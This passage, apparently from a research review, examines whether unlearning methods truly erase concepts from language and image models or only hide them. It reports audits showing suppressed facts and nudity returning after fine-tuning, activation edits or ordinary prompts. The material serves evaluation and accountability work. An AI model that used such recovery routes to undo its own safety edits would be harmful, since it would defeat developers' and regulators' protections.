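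One way to test whether a concept is gone or only harder to reach is to multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability. The neuron supports the answer if the product is positive and opposes it if the product is negative. For most of the methods tested this way, opposition grew by more than support shrank, which suggests that they had mainly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

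With one of these methods, the model's internal signals in some of the later layers favoured the correct answer over a wrong one only about 20 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. A score so far below chance also suggests that the model still had the information, as with the handwritten digits that Ilharco and colleagues' task vector suppressed.

Yang and colleagues then trained the models further. They tested a Llama model with 3 billion weights on questions about celebrities that it got wrong after unlearning. After training on a tenth of the forgotten facts, the model answered 18 to 68 per cent of the remaining questions correctly, depending on the unlearning method. After training on 1,000 harmless instructions instead, it answered 14 to 33 per cent correctly.

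They treat both results as the return of forgotten knowledge, but that interpretation of the second is doubtful. Each question had three options, so guessing would score 33 per cent. Because the model answered every test question wrongly at first, any training that unsettled its choices would have raised the score. The higher scores after training on forgotten facts are better evidence, and so is the 64 per cent that a Qwen model reached after harmless training with one of the methods.

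A version of unlearning that penalises the growth of opposition was harder to reverse. After training on a tenth of the forgotten facts, the Llama model recovered only 15 per cent of the answers to the rest. UNDO, which adds noise and then distils the model, is another attempt to remove what ordinary unlearning leaves behind.

### When is suppression enough?

One reply to these audits is that most users can't do what the auditors did. Someone who types prompts into a company's website can't insert signals between layers, replace the text embedding with arbitrary numbers or retrain the model. If the developer only wants to keep nudity out of the pictures, it may not matter whether the weights could still produce it. *Finding DoRI* partly supports this, describing run-time defences as useful for models that people reach only through a company's servers.

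Even there, the edit has to work on ordinary prompts, and it often doesn't. Zhu generated 1,500 pictures from each edited model with plain requests for nudity. The detector still found nudity in 16.4 per cent of the pictures after UCE, 9.8 per cent after ESD and 1.4 per cent after RECE, compared with 88.2 per cent for the unedited model. At RECE's rate, a million such requests would yield about 14,000 nude pictures. (Two other detectors gave very different percentages but ranked the edits in the same order.)

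Further editing can help. Zhu targeted the failures with a second formula-based edit, which reduced UCE's failure rate from 16.2 per cent, measured on a fresh set of pictures, to none in 1,500. Edits in random directions reduced it to 1.4 per cent, so much of the improvement didn't depend on targeting the failures. Targeting mattered more for churches after RECE, where the targeted edit cut the rate from 7.1 to 2.1 per cent and the random one raised it to 8.8.

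A closed service may also let users upload a picture and have the model fill in a missing part. The *Starry Night* result is then relevant, because the picture supplies the cue that the prompt no longer provides.

Suppression is a much weaker protection once users have the weights. They can choose any input, change the activations or train the model further, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. Yang and colleagues point out that paid fine-tuning services create some of the same risk without releasing the weights, because customers can train the model on their own data.

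Making the concept harder to reach is also insufficient if the developer has promised, or has a legal duty, to delete someone's data. Goel and colleagues argue that checking outputs can't establish deletion, and compare such checks to testing a program without reading its source code. Their audit needs the model's activations before and after the edit, so an outside regulator could run it only with the developer's cooperation.
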